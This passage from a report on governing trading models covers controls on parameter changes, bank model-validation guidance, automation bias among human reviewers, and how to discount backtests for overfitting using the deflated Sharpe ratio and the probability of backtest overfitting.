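When staff need to adjust a parameter too often for each change to get its own sign-off, the approver can approve a range, say 0.1 to 0.3, after tests at both ends and in between. Software should reject any value outside that range, much as Nasdaq's order timer can't leave its approved range. If several parameters are adjustable, the tests should include combinations, because values that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

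### How four controls would have acted

| Control | Effect on the alleged changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Prevents them, if modellers cannot write to the live database | Someone must still be able to write to it |
| Log of changes | Records each one, with the name and time | Useless if nobody reads it or if the modeller can edit it |
| Two-person approval | Requires a colleague to accept each one | The colleague may not understand the effect |
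| Comparison with the approved version | Reveals the first one within a day | Needs a protected copy of the approved version |

Restricting write access is the simplest control, and Two Sigma could have introduced it soon after the warning. Modellers need to read live parameters but not write to them. They can submit a new version to a release program that writes only approved values. Traders must still be able to stop a faulty model immediately, so the firm should keep the kill switch separate from the parameters. A few administrators will always have write access, so access rights alone cannot prevent them from making unapproved changes.

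A log doesn't prevent improper changes. It should record the old and new values, the time and the person, in a place where the people who change models can't edit it. Otherwise, someone who alters parameters to hide earlier changes could alter the log too. If a firm logs 2,000 parameter changes a year and 14 are improper, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has only about a 50% chance of seeing any of the 14. A program can compare all 2,000 with the list of approvals and report every change without one. At Two Sigma, such a log would also have shown whether unapproved changes were as common as Wu claims.

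With two-person approval, the modeller must explain each change to a colleague who can refuse it. The colleague needs to know how the change affects the model's forecasts, as well as which parameter changed. Someone told only that parameter 7 changes from 0.2 to 0.9 would learn very little, but someone told that the correlation with model A's forecasts rises from 0.15 to 0.95 would have an obvious reason to ask why. Someone other than the modeller should calculate that correlation, on data the modeller did not choose. If the prosecutors are right about the misleading tests, a colleague who relied on Wu's own results would probably have approved the changes.

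Each morning, a program calculates a fingerprint of the live parameters, the same kind that could have found Knight's outdated server, and compares it with that of the approved version. This catches changes made by any route, including those by an administrator. Spread evenly over the 21 months of alleged changes, the $165 million in losses comes to nearly $8 million a month, or a little under $400,000 per trading day. The real losses were surely less even, but a daily check would have cut them to a small fraction.

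A modeller who knows when the check runs could change a parameter after it and restore the old value overnight. It is safer to have the trading program calculate the fingerprint whenever it loads a model, and refuse to trade if that fingerprint isn't on the approved list. Someone outside the modelling team has to maintain the list. This is probably the strongest of the four controls, although it doesn't protect against flaws in the approved version.

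### Policies made of fitted numbers

In a learned policy, almost all of the behaviour lies in parameters. The code of a neural network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. It can stay the same while the policy changes completely. A very small policy shows the effect:

shares to sell this minute = 400 − *w* × (gap between bid and ask, in cents)

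Training sets *w* to 50. The policy then sells 350 shares when the gap is one cent and 150 when it is five cents, so it slows down when trading is expensive. If someone changes *w* to −50, the policy sells 450 shares at one cent and 650 at five cents, so it speeds up when trading is expensive. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the code would miss the change.

With one weight, a reviewer could at least notice the changed sign. In a network with 50,000 weights, a refit changes nearly all of them, and a list of the changed values is practically unreadable. Two-person approval of a learned policy therefore has to rely on what the policy does. The Amsterdam broker's comparison of versions on a fixed set of market situations would work here too.

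A fingerprint does not show whether a change matters. A comparison of behaviour measures the size of the change, but only in the situations tested. Someone who knew those situations could fit a policy that acts normally in them and differently elsewhere, so the people who run the comparison should add situations that the developers have not seen.

The fingerprint must also cover the numbers used to scale the network's inputs, the definitions of those inputs and the exact file that runs on the live servers. Suppose a policy divides the number of unsold shares by 10,000 before passing it to the network, and someone changes the divisor to 1,000. The weights are identical, but the network now reacts as if it had ten times as many shares left and may sell much too fast. Developers often convert a network to a less precise number format to make it faster, so the tests should use the converted file.

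Weekly refits can allow unapproved changes even when the weights are locked. A developer who can't write to the live system may still control the training data or the reward, and could use either to skew the weights. The release program would then install the skewed weights, and every fingerprint would match. The firm should therefore keep the training data, code, settings and random seeds for each version, so that someone else can repeat the refit. The repeated refit may not give exactly the same weights, because some hardware adds numbers in a varying order, but the two versions should make nearly the same decisions. If they don't, the designated person should withhold approval until the developers can explain the difference.

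## Independent model validation at banks

Prosecutors allege that the modeller at Two Sigma tested his own models on misleading data. Banks guard against this with validation, in which people who did not build a model assess whether it is sound and fit for its use. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued the best-known guidance on validation, SR 11-7, in April 2011. It deals with model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. It called for validators who had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid.

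On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

### The guidance now in force

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

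The new guidance is looser about independence. The agencies want validators to be independent enough to stay objective, but they judge a validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the organisation. This is partly sensible, because a separate department that knows nothing about reinforcement learning would probably do worse than a skilled analyst from another trading desk. But that analyst may later need a favourable review from the same developers. The agencies mention such conflicts of interest and leave each bank to manage them.

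The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude deterministic, rule-based software not based on such theories. A learned execution policy would normally count as a model. A simple TWAP program would not, and neither would Knight Capital's order router, despite the damage it caused.

A footnote excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI because both are new and changing fast, but other AI models remain covered. The agencies do not define "agentic", so it is unclear which trading systems the exclusion covers. Researchers call almost any reinforcement-learning program an agent, while bankers more often use the word for systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, frequently with a language model. An execution policy that can only choose an order's size and price looks more like a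 traditional model, although nobody approves its individual orders.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives one of its examples, in which a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The OCC therefore does not seem to reserve the word "agent" for language models. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank gains little by disputing whether its trading policy is an agent. It should record its decision and validate the policy either way.

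The British Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it.

| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 |
| Banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Those with approval to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
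| AI | Excludes generative and agentic AI | Includes AI, with a sub-principle on its risks |
| Validation | By people independent enough to be objective | "Independent model validation" is one of five principles |
| Responsibility | The bank defines the roles | A senior manager answers for the whole framework |

SS1/23 appears to have changed only once in 2026, with a minor amendment in April. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) gives banks that newly receive approval for their own capital models 12 months to comply. A British bank without that approval must still follow the authority's separate statement on algorithmic trading.

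### Effective challenge

Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. According to the Federal Reserve, these experts need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation.

Suppose a bank has trained a policy to sell 10,000 shares of a stock within 30 minutes. A validator with expertise notices that the simulated buyers never withdraw their bids. If the validator is independent of the trading desk, they can report this even if the desk has already promised the policy to clients. But if the validator lacks authority within the bank, the bank may ignore the report.

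The validators' standing is the easiest of these to check. If the last 20 validations led to no change in any model, weak challenge is a more likely explanation than exceptionally good developers.

### The reward and the simulator

To assess a model's conceptual soundness, the validator reviews its design, including its assumptions, data, construction and the tests the developers ran, and documents the result. The agencies accept that for some models, measuring how inputs affect the output or comparing the model with others is more practical than evaluating its theory.

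The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants no longer considered it workable to focus on how a complex model turns inputs into outputs, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the whole system. This change would save the firms work, but their argument is reasonable for a network with 50,000 weights. It does not apply to the rest of a reinforcement-learning policy, because a validator can read the reward, the list of inputs, the permitted actions and the simulator's rules in full. Many of the worst mistakes are in these parts.

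Suppose the New York bank's reward compares each trade with the midpoint just before that trade. The policy sells ten blocks of 1,000 shares, each at one cent below the current midpoint, and each block pushes the midpoint down by two cents. By this measure the sale costs one cent a share, or $100. Measured against the starting midpoint, the blocks cost 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 cents a share, or $1,000 in total. The policy would learn to treat pushing the price down as free, because the reward leaves out the other $900.

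The validator can test the reward formula without the network by writing ten hypothetical sales by hand, asking an experienced trader to rank them, and scoring them with the formula. If the formula gives a high score to a sale that the trader considers terrible, the developers have to explain why.

For the simulator, the validator can repeat the realism tests that researchers apply to simulated markets and then ask how wrong market impact would have to be to reverse the result. Suppose the policy's simulated cost is 1.0 basis point from the gap between bid and ask and 2.5 from market impact, while TWAP's is 2.5 and 1.5. The policy wins, at 3.5 basis points against 4.0. If real impact is *m* times as large as simulated impact, the costs become:

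policy = 1.0 + 2.5*m*

TWAP = 2.5 + 1.5*m*

The two costs are equal when *m* is 1.5, meaning that real impact is 50 percent larger than the simulator's. The validator can then check the bank's records of past orders to see whether impact could be that large. If the records can't rule it out, the simulation does not establish that the policy is cheaper.

A bank may also train several policies in the same simulator. The agencies want banks to consider risks that affect several models at once, so someone should keep a list of the policies trained in each simulator. If a validator finds a flaw in a simulator, the bank needs to review the approvals of all the policies trained in it.

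### Conditions the policy has never seen

A neural network produces an output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. If the gap between bid and ask never exceeded six cents in the training data, the validator can set it to 30 cents and record what the policy does. The validator can do the same with an empty order book.

A combination of inputs can be new to the policy even when each value is familiar, so checking each input separately is not enough. The New York policy sells steadily, so in training it may never have had 9,000 shares left with two minutes to go. That can easily happen in live trading, for example after a trading halt. The validator can start the simulator in that situation and see whether the policy finishes the order, sells everything at once or does nothing.

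The validator can check that the policy reacts in a sensible direction when an input changes. For example, if less time remains but the order book and number of shares left to sell are the same, the policy should normally sell at least as many shares. A program can test 10,000 pairs of cases that differ only in the time remaining and list the exceptions for a trader to review.

All of these tests treat the network as a closed box and cover only a small share of its possible inputs. If a policy has ten inputs and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations, and a million tests cover 0.01 percent of them. Testing can find bad behaviour but can't prove that none exists, so the bank also needs limits outside the network and a fallback.

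### Real outcomes and a simple benchmark

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what actually happened. Bank regulators count backtesting as a form of outcomes analysis, which makes sense for a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank's predictions did not affect past borrowers. A trading policy's backtest, however, includes guesses about how the market would have responded to its orders, so its results can't be compared with real outcomes until the live pilot starts.

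A fair pilot should compare the policy with a benchmark that trades in the same weeks. The bank can assign each incoming order at random to the policy or to TWAP. Because chance affects TWAP's costs too, detecting a saving of 2 basis points takes about 1,800 orders in each group, twice the 900 calculated earlier for a pilot of the policy alone. At 40 orders a day across both groups, the pilot would last 90 trading days.

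The validator can test the simulator's predictions much sooner than the policy's savings. Suppose the simulator predicts that 94 percent of the policy's limit orders will fill within a minute. After 200 separate orders, chance would typically move the observed figure by less than two percentage points. If only 80 percent fill, the simulator is wrong about something important, which is a good reason to stop the pilot and investigate without waiting 90 days. An early match on fills would not establish that the policy saves money.

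### Monitoring and triggers for withdrawal

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when markets, clients or data change. The developers, the validator and the trading desk should agree before release on what would trigger the model's withdrawal, because a desk that has come to rely on a policy will find reasons to keep it. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum that the Bank of England co-chairs, record a similar suggestion that firms set circuit breakers in advance for some high-risk uses of AI.

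The New York bank might choose these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An input leaves its training range | A program gives the remaining shares to TWAP immediately |
| A pre-trade control blocks one of the policy's orders | The trader stops the policy until the developers explain the order |
| Over 200 orders, fills drop 5 points below the simulator's prediction | The risk manager halves the order limits, and the validator re-examines the simulator |
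| Over 200 orders, the average cost is 6 basis points above the approved estimate | The trader suspends the policy until it passes a new validation |
| Daily volume reaches twice the level at approval | The validator decides whether the earlier tests still suffice |

The threshold for the cost trigger has to balance false alarms against missed problems. The average cost of 200 orders varies by about 2.1 basis points from chance alone, so a trigger at 2 basis points would suspend a good policy about 17 percent of the time. A trigger at 6 basis points would cause almost no false alarms, but it would miss a policy that really costs 6 basis points too much in about half of all 200-order sets. The other triggers have to catch those cases.

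The volume trigger reflects the agencies' view that a model's materiality depends on how much business relies on it and for what purpose. A light review may be enough for a policy that sells $5 million of shares a day. If the desk later uses it to sell $500 million a day, a mistake costs a hundred times as much, even if the code and weights have not changed.

The fallback also needs testing. If the policy stops with 9,000 shares left and two minutes to go, a TWAP program that takes over will sell them very quickly.

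### How well people find a machine's mistakes

Validators and approvers can only use this evidence if they notice what is wrong with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Most experiments on it come from fields other than trading.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead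 of fairness.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

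| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 percent, and the group whose advice left out those errors scored about 85 percent.

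Showing reviewers how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A validation report with 60 pages on network architecture could have the same effect on a committee.

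### From single cases to a committee's approval

None of these experiments tested a committee that reviews a trading policy once before release. Their participants judged one case after another, usually within minutes, with the machine's answer in front of them. A committee has days, several members and the power to order more tests, which should make it better at finding errors. The radiologists' percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a committee would miss a flaw.

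In other ways, the committee's task is harder. A radiologist can form an independent opinion from the mammogram, but a committee that relies on simulated results sees only the developers' version of the market. It also gets little practice, because flaws in an approved policy may take months to appear, and people may never trace the losses back to the policy. The finding about bankers who followed both systems equally is probably the one that applies best to committees, because their members also work for the company that hopes to profit.

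A bank can make automation bias less likely by having each member of the approval committee write down, before opening the results, what trading cost they expect and what would make them refuse. It can also test how well the committee detects faults by planting known ones in test files. Suppose the head of validation plants ten over a year, such as a reward with the wrong midpoint or a backtest that uses future prices, and the committee finds four. With only ten faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 12 to 74 percent, but most banks know even less about their approvers. Someone has to make sure that none of the planted files leads to a real release.

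### Judgement or false assurance

Human approval can add knowledge that is missing from the tests and training data. For example, a risk manager may know that the exchange will change its fees next month or that a large client is about to move its orders elsewhere. Approval also establishes who is accountable for the policy. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. This seems right for an execution policy that sends an order every second, because a person can be accountable for the decision to let it trade but cannot usefully approve each order.

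By contrast, Green (2022) argues that requiring human approval does harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the requirement then lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

A bank could suffer from the same effect. Suppose one in ten policies that reach the committee has a serious flaw, and the committee catches 30 percent of the flawed ones and approves every sound one. About 7 percent of the approved policies are then flawed, down from 10 percent before review. Suppose the trading desk takes the approval as proof of safety and raises the order limit from 500 shares to 5,000. If losses grow in proportion to order size, the expected loss from flaws is about seven times what it would have been with no committee and the old limit.

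A committee can be poor at detecting errors and still be a good way to assign responsibility. The danger is using its signature as a reason to relax other controls. The validators' tests and the pilot should determine the limits, and the committee should be free to tighten them.

In the OCC's framework for examiners, as Greenberg Traurig describes it, effective oversight also depends on the conditions of review. Reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action, and their oversight can become less effective when they have many approvals to handle. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight worked. For a trading policy, the most useful record would list the objections reviewers raised, the extra tests they ordered and the changes developers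 made in response.

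## How far to discount a simulated result

Validators should ask how many backtests the developers ran before deciding how much weight to give the one submitted. A firm that trains 100 versions of a policy and submits the best one has selected partly for skill and partly for luck, and the luck will not carry over to live trading. Because of this problem, called backtest overfitting, the backtest overstates what the policy will earn even if the code is correct and the data are accurate.

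### The best of 100 worthless policies

Suppose a firm trains 100 versions of a stock-picking policy, and none has any skill, so the true Sharpe ratio of each is zero. Over one year of data, the measured ratios will typically fall within about 1 of zero by chance alone. About 16 of the 100 will score above 1, and the best will score much higher.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the highest annual Sharpe ratio to expect among *N* independent worthless strategies:

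expected highest ratio ≈ [0.423 × z(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(*N* × 2.718))] ÷ √(years of data)

Here z(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For 100 strategies and one year, z(0.99) is 2.326 and z(0.9963) is 2.680, so the result is 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680, or about 2.5. Luck alone produces this ratio, which many investors would be very pleased with.

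More data lowers the best Sharpe ratio expected by chance, but slowly. With four years of data instead of one, the expected best of 100 versions falls by half, to about 1.3. With five years, a developer who tries only 45 independent versions should still expect a ratio of 1 from the best of them. The number of possible versions grows quickly with the number of settings. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 possible versions, and the best of those should exceed 2.6 on one year of data.

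Bailey and colleagues demonstrated this on about four years of randomly generated prices. They tested 8,800 hand-written rules that differed in the day of the month on which they traded, how long they held a position, when they cut losses, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Judged as if it were the only rule tested, it appeared to have less than a 1 percent chance of being worthless, even though the prices contained no pattern.

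The usual remedy is to hold back some data for a final test, but this works only if the developers use that data once. If they test all 100 worthless versions on a second year, two or three will score above 1 in both years.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare a backtest with the luckiest of the worthless strategies instead of with zero. The calculation needs these inputs:

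- SR, the measured Sharpe ratio per day, and *T*, the number of daily returns
- the skewness of the returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains
- their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are common
- *N*, the number of independent strategies tried
- the spread of Sharpe ratios among the strategies tried, as a standard deviation

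The first step is to calculate the benchmark, SR₀. It is the spread multiplied by the expression in square brackets in the previous formula. The second step gives the deflated ratio, which is a probability:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

Suppose the best of the firm's 100 versions has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 252 trading days, or 0.189 per day. The benchmark is 2.53 per year, or 0.159 per day. If returns are normal, the z-score is 0.46 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 68 percent. The usual minimum is 95 percent, which would require an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.2.

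The next table applies the same calculation to the same backtest and changes only the number of versions that the developers report.

| Versions reported | Benchmark (annual) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Over 99% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 92% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 40% |

A developer who tried 1,000 versions and reports only ten can therefore present a probably worthless policy as a promising one. The approver cannot detect this from the returns, because they are identical in every row. The other corrections matter much less here. If the returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, which means frequent extreme days, the 68 percent would fall only to 66 percent.

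The 68 percent figure describes how clearly the measured ratio exceeds the benchmark. It is not the chance that the policy has skill, although *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reads its own result of 40 percent that way. The chance of real skill also depends on how common skill is among the policies that a firm tries, which nobody knows. The calculation assumes that daily returns are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, and markets often violate both assumptions.

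In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu instead convert the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio, which is the same number over one year, and then require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. A t-ratio of 3.0 has about a 0.27 percent probability of arising by chance in a single test. The simplest adjustment multiplies this by the 100 tests and gives 27 percent, far above the customary 5 percent threshold. The two methods measure different things, but the firm could not claim under either one that its backtest proves skill.

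### Counting the attempts

Both methods depend on an honest count of attempts, which is easy to get wrong. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Running each one five times makes 60 runs. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12, but one who picks the best single run has chosen from a larger set. The same applies to reinforcement learning, where developers often train one design several times from different random starting points. If they keep the best run, each starting point counts as another attempt.

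Counting every run separately can also be too harsh, because similar versions tend to make the same trades and share the same luck. The best of the 8,800 rules tested on random prices scored about as well as the formula predicts for the best of 100 independent rules. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* groups similar strategies into clusters and counts the clusters. A committee could ask for the deflated ratio under both counts. If the policy passes only when the developers treat 100 versions as five, they should explain why the versions are so alike.

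The number of strategy versions tried should come from a record that the backtesting software writes automatically. *What survives honest evaluation* (2026) describes a system that records every version evaluated in a search for strategies developed with language models. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) lists 545 attempts for a 139-day test, which put the benchmark Sharpe ratio at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. No strategy came close to it. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42 percent.

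### The probability of backtest overfitting

The second method, from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), tests the selection process. It measures how often the version that looks best on one half of the data does worse than the typical version on the other half. The developers need the returns of every version over the same dates. They then follow these steps:

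1. Divide the dates into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Take half of the blocks and find the version with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
3. Rank that version against all the others on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks.
5. Calculate how often the winner ranked below the median.

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks. This table uses invented results for the firm's 100 versions, with one block per quarter.

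| Quarters used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank in the other two quarters | Below the median? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Version 17 | 71 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Version 17 | 58 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | Version 62 | 23 | No |
| 2 and 3 | Version 8 | 84 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | Version 62 | 35 | No |
| 3 and 4 | Version 8 | 66 | Yes |

The winner ranks below the median in four of the six combinations, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67 percent. Picking a version at random would have done better. Six combinations are too few for a reliable estimate. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most uses, which give 12,870 combinations.

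Their tests suggest that the method works. For the 8,800 rules on random prices, it gave a probability of 55 percent, close to the 50 percent that pure luck should produce. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the probability fell to 13 percent.

If the developers delete the versions that did badly, the ranks no longer describe the whole search, and Bailey and colleagues warn that this method too will then underestimate overfitting. They compare this to removing patients from a drug trial once the drug has failed to help them. Adding versions that could never work also makes overfitting look less likely than it is, because even a mediocre winner will rank above them.

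A good policy can still have a high probability of overfitting. If all 100 versions are good and nearly equal, the winner's rank will be almost random, and the probability will be near 50 percent. The method gives every block the same weight and assumes that the data contain the kinds of market in which the policy will trade. Developers should not use the probability as a training target, because a policy chosen for a low value has been overfitted to that measure instead.

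### Errors that no deflation removes

These methods correct for luck, but a simulated result can also be wrong because the simulator is wrong. The difference is clearest with an execution policy.

With random variation of 30 basis points per order, as in the earlier pilot example, each version's average cost over 900 simulated orders is uncertain by 1 basis point. If 100 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of them will appear to save about 2.5 basis points by luck. Simulating 90,000 orders reduces this apparent saving to 0.25 basis points, as long as the extra orders cover new trading days and do not repeat the same recorded prices.

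Testing on more orders will not reduce an error in the simulator itself. If the simulated buyers never withdraw their bids, every version that sells too fast will appear to have low trading costs in every block of data. The version that wins in some blocks will then also win in the others, and the probability of backtest overfitting will be close to zero. That result shows only that the policy exploits the same flaw every time, though an approver might take it for strong evidence. Such a flaw is also a more likely explanation than luck for the gap between Nasdaq's simulated gain of 31.7 percent and its first live reports.

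### How well backtests have predicted later results

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies with their results on at least six months of later data. The strategies came from Quantopian, a now-closed website where the public wrote and backtested trading programs. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the differences in later performance. A strategy whose backtest was two standard deviations better than average would therefore be expected to do only about 0.3 standard deviations better than average afterwards. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for strategies that their developers had backtested more often, as the formulas above predict.

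The study is ten years old. Its strategies came from a public website, and professional firms may select theirs more carefully, so the 2.5 percent figure is a poor guide to any particular firm.

Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises a later study, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), of rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients. The median Sharpe ratio was 73 percent lower in live use than in the backtest, and the drop was larger for complex strategies than for simple ones. Changed markets may explain some of that decline, as in the 2026 experiment with 32 trading methods, where a change of dates reduced performance more than the move to real money did.

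A 73 percent discount would reduce the ratio for the firm's policy from 3.0 to 0.8. This estimate is crude, because a learned policy for picking shares may differ a lot from a bank's index strategy, but it is still useful for planning. If the committee would not approve the policy at 0.8, the case for it depends on the policy holding up better than the typical strategy in that study. At 0.8, the policy would also need more than six years of live trading before its average return was two standard errors above zero.

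### What 18 studies of language-model traders left out

A committee can apply a discount only if it knows how the developers produced the result. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues reviewed how well 18 papers on trading with language models report this, judging each on six threats to the validity of its results. The table shows how many papers gave full, partial or no information.

| Threat | What an approver needs to know | Full | Partial | None | Not applicable |
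|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the model see only information available at the time? | 0 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Model memory | Could the model already know the outcomes? | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Choice of assets | Did the researchers choose assets without hindsight? | 0 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Costs | Do the returns include fees and other trading costs? | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Selection and reruns | Did they correct for choosing the best setup, and repeat the runs? | 0 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
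| Market periods | Are there separate results for at least two periods? | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues found that no paper gave full information on any of the first five threats, and that none calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a probability of overfitting. For example, FinMem's developers chose the system's attitude to risk by the highest return in the test period. They ran the test five times, but repetition does not correct for that choice, because all five runs used a setting they already knew had done well.

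Timing errors, biased company selection and ignored trading costs can be just as damaging. A backtest has a timing error if a policy uses the day's closing price to decide on a trade and then trades at that same price. The FinCon study included only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so a company could qualify because of events that had not yet happened when the simulated trading began. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, one of the agents in the 32-method experiment, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them.

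Model memory affects only systems built on pretrained models. A language model is trained on text up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If the cutoff is December 2024 and a researcher backtests the model on 2023, the training text may include thousands of articles about which shares rose that year. The model can then pick the winners without any forecasting skill. Supplying only news from 2023 doesn't prevent this, because the information is already in the model's weights.

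It is difficult to check whether a model has memorized past prices. A model that fails to answer one question about a past share price may still give the price in response to a different question. Developers can hide company names, but the remaining details often identify the company. They can use a model trained only on text from before the test period, if the dates of the text are reliable, or test only on dates after the model's training cutoff. Testing after the cutoff is simpler, but market conditions also change, so a fall in returns doesn't prove that the earlier results came from memory. Paper trading avoids the memory problem because the prices come after the model's training.

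Xu and colleagues chose the 18 papers by exploratory reading, so the counts don't measure how common these gaps are in the field. They refined their criteria during the review and did not rerun any of the systems. Readers can't rule out bias when a report is "partial" or missing, but the results may still be unbiased. Of the 108 judgements, 20 are "not applicable", mostly because some papers only proposed a design or simulated a market.

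The review also has errors. It lists four papers as reporting separate market periods adequately in the text, but six in the table. At least one reference is plainly wrong, since a paper on cryptography for medical diagnosis is cited to support a statement about flawed backtests. These errors don't affect the main finding, which depends on what the 18 papers left out, but the exact counts deserve some caution.

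### A disclosure for the approval committee

Suppose the firm's developers write this in their request for approval:

> Our AI policy achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.0 in testing and is ready for live trading.

The number is correct, but the committee can't tell what it means. A better version, with invented details, might read:

> The policy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 in a replay of recorded order books for 50 UK shares from January to December 2025. Other traders in the replay do not respond to the policy's orders. The result includes exchange fees and the recorded gap between bid and ask, but not market impact. If costs were twice as high, the ratio would be 1.9. The developers trained 100 versions, all listed in the attached log, and chose the best one on the 2025 data. The best of 100 independent worthless versions would be expected to reach about 2.5. The deflated Sharpe ratio is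 68 percent, below the firm's standard of 95 percent. From January to March 2026, on data that no version had used, the annual Sharpe ratio was 0.9, with a 95 percent range from −3.0 to 4.8. The policy has sent no real orders, and its fills, its delays, the effect of its orders on prices and its behaviour in a crash are unknown. The developers request a three-month pilot with positions of at most £200,000. They do not claim that the policy is profitable.

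The second version is much less impressive but makes a better case for approval. The evidence can support a small pilot, which the committee can accept without believing in the 3.0.

The line on costs is probably the most informative. Doubling the costs lowers the ratio to 1.9, which is below the 2.5 expected from luck. Market impact alone might double them, so the committee should ask for a measurement of it before discussing profit. The result from early 2026 does little to confirm the policy, because its range is wide enough to fit either a worthless policy or an excellent one. The developers should still report it, but they must not choose a different version because of it. If they do, the quarter becomes part of the search, and they need new data for the final test.

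The committee should also check the log. It could pick a few dates when the developers were working and look for the backtests they ran. If the log lists 100 versions but the computing bill suggests 1,000, using the larger number lowers the deflated ratio from 68 percent to 40 percent.

A disclosure like this is for people inside the firm who can question the developers. A firm that shows the same result to clients must also follow advertising rules.

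## Legal limits on advertising simulated performance

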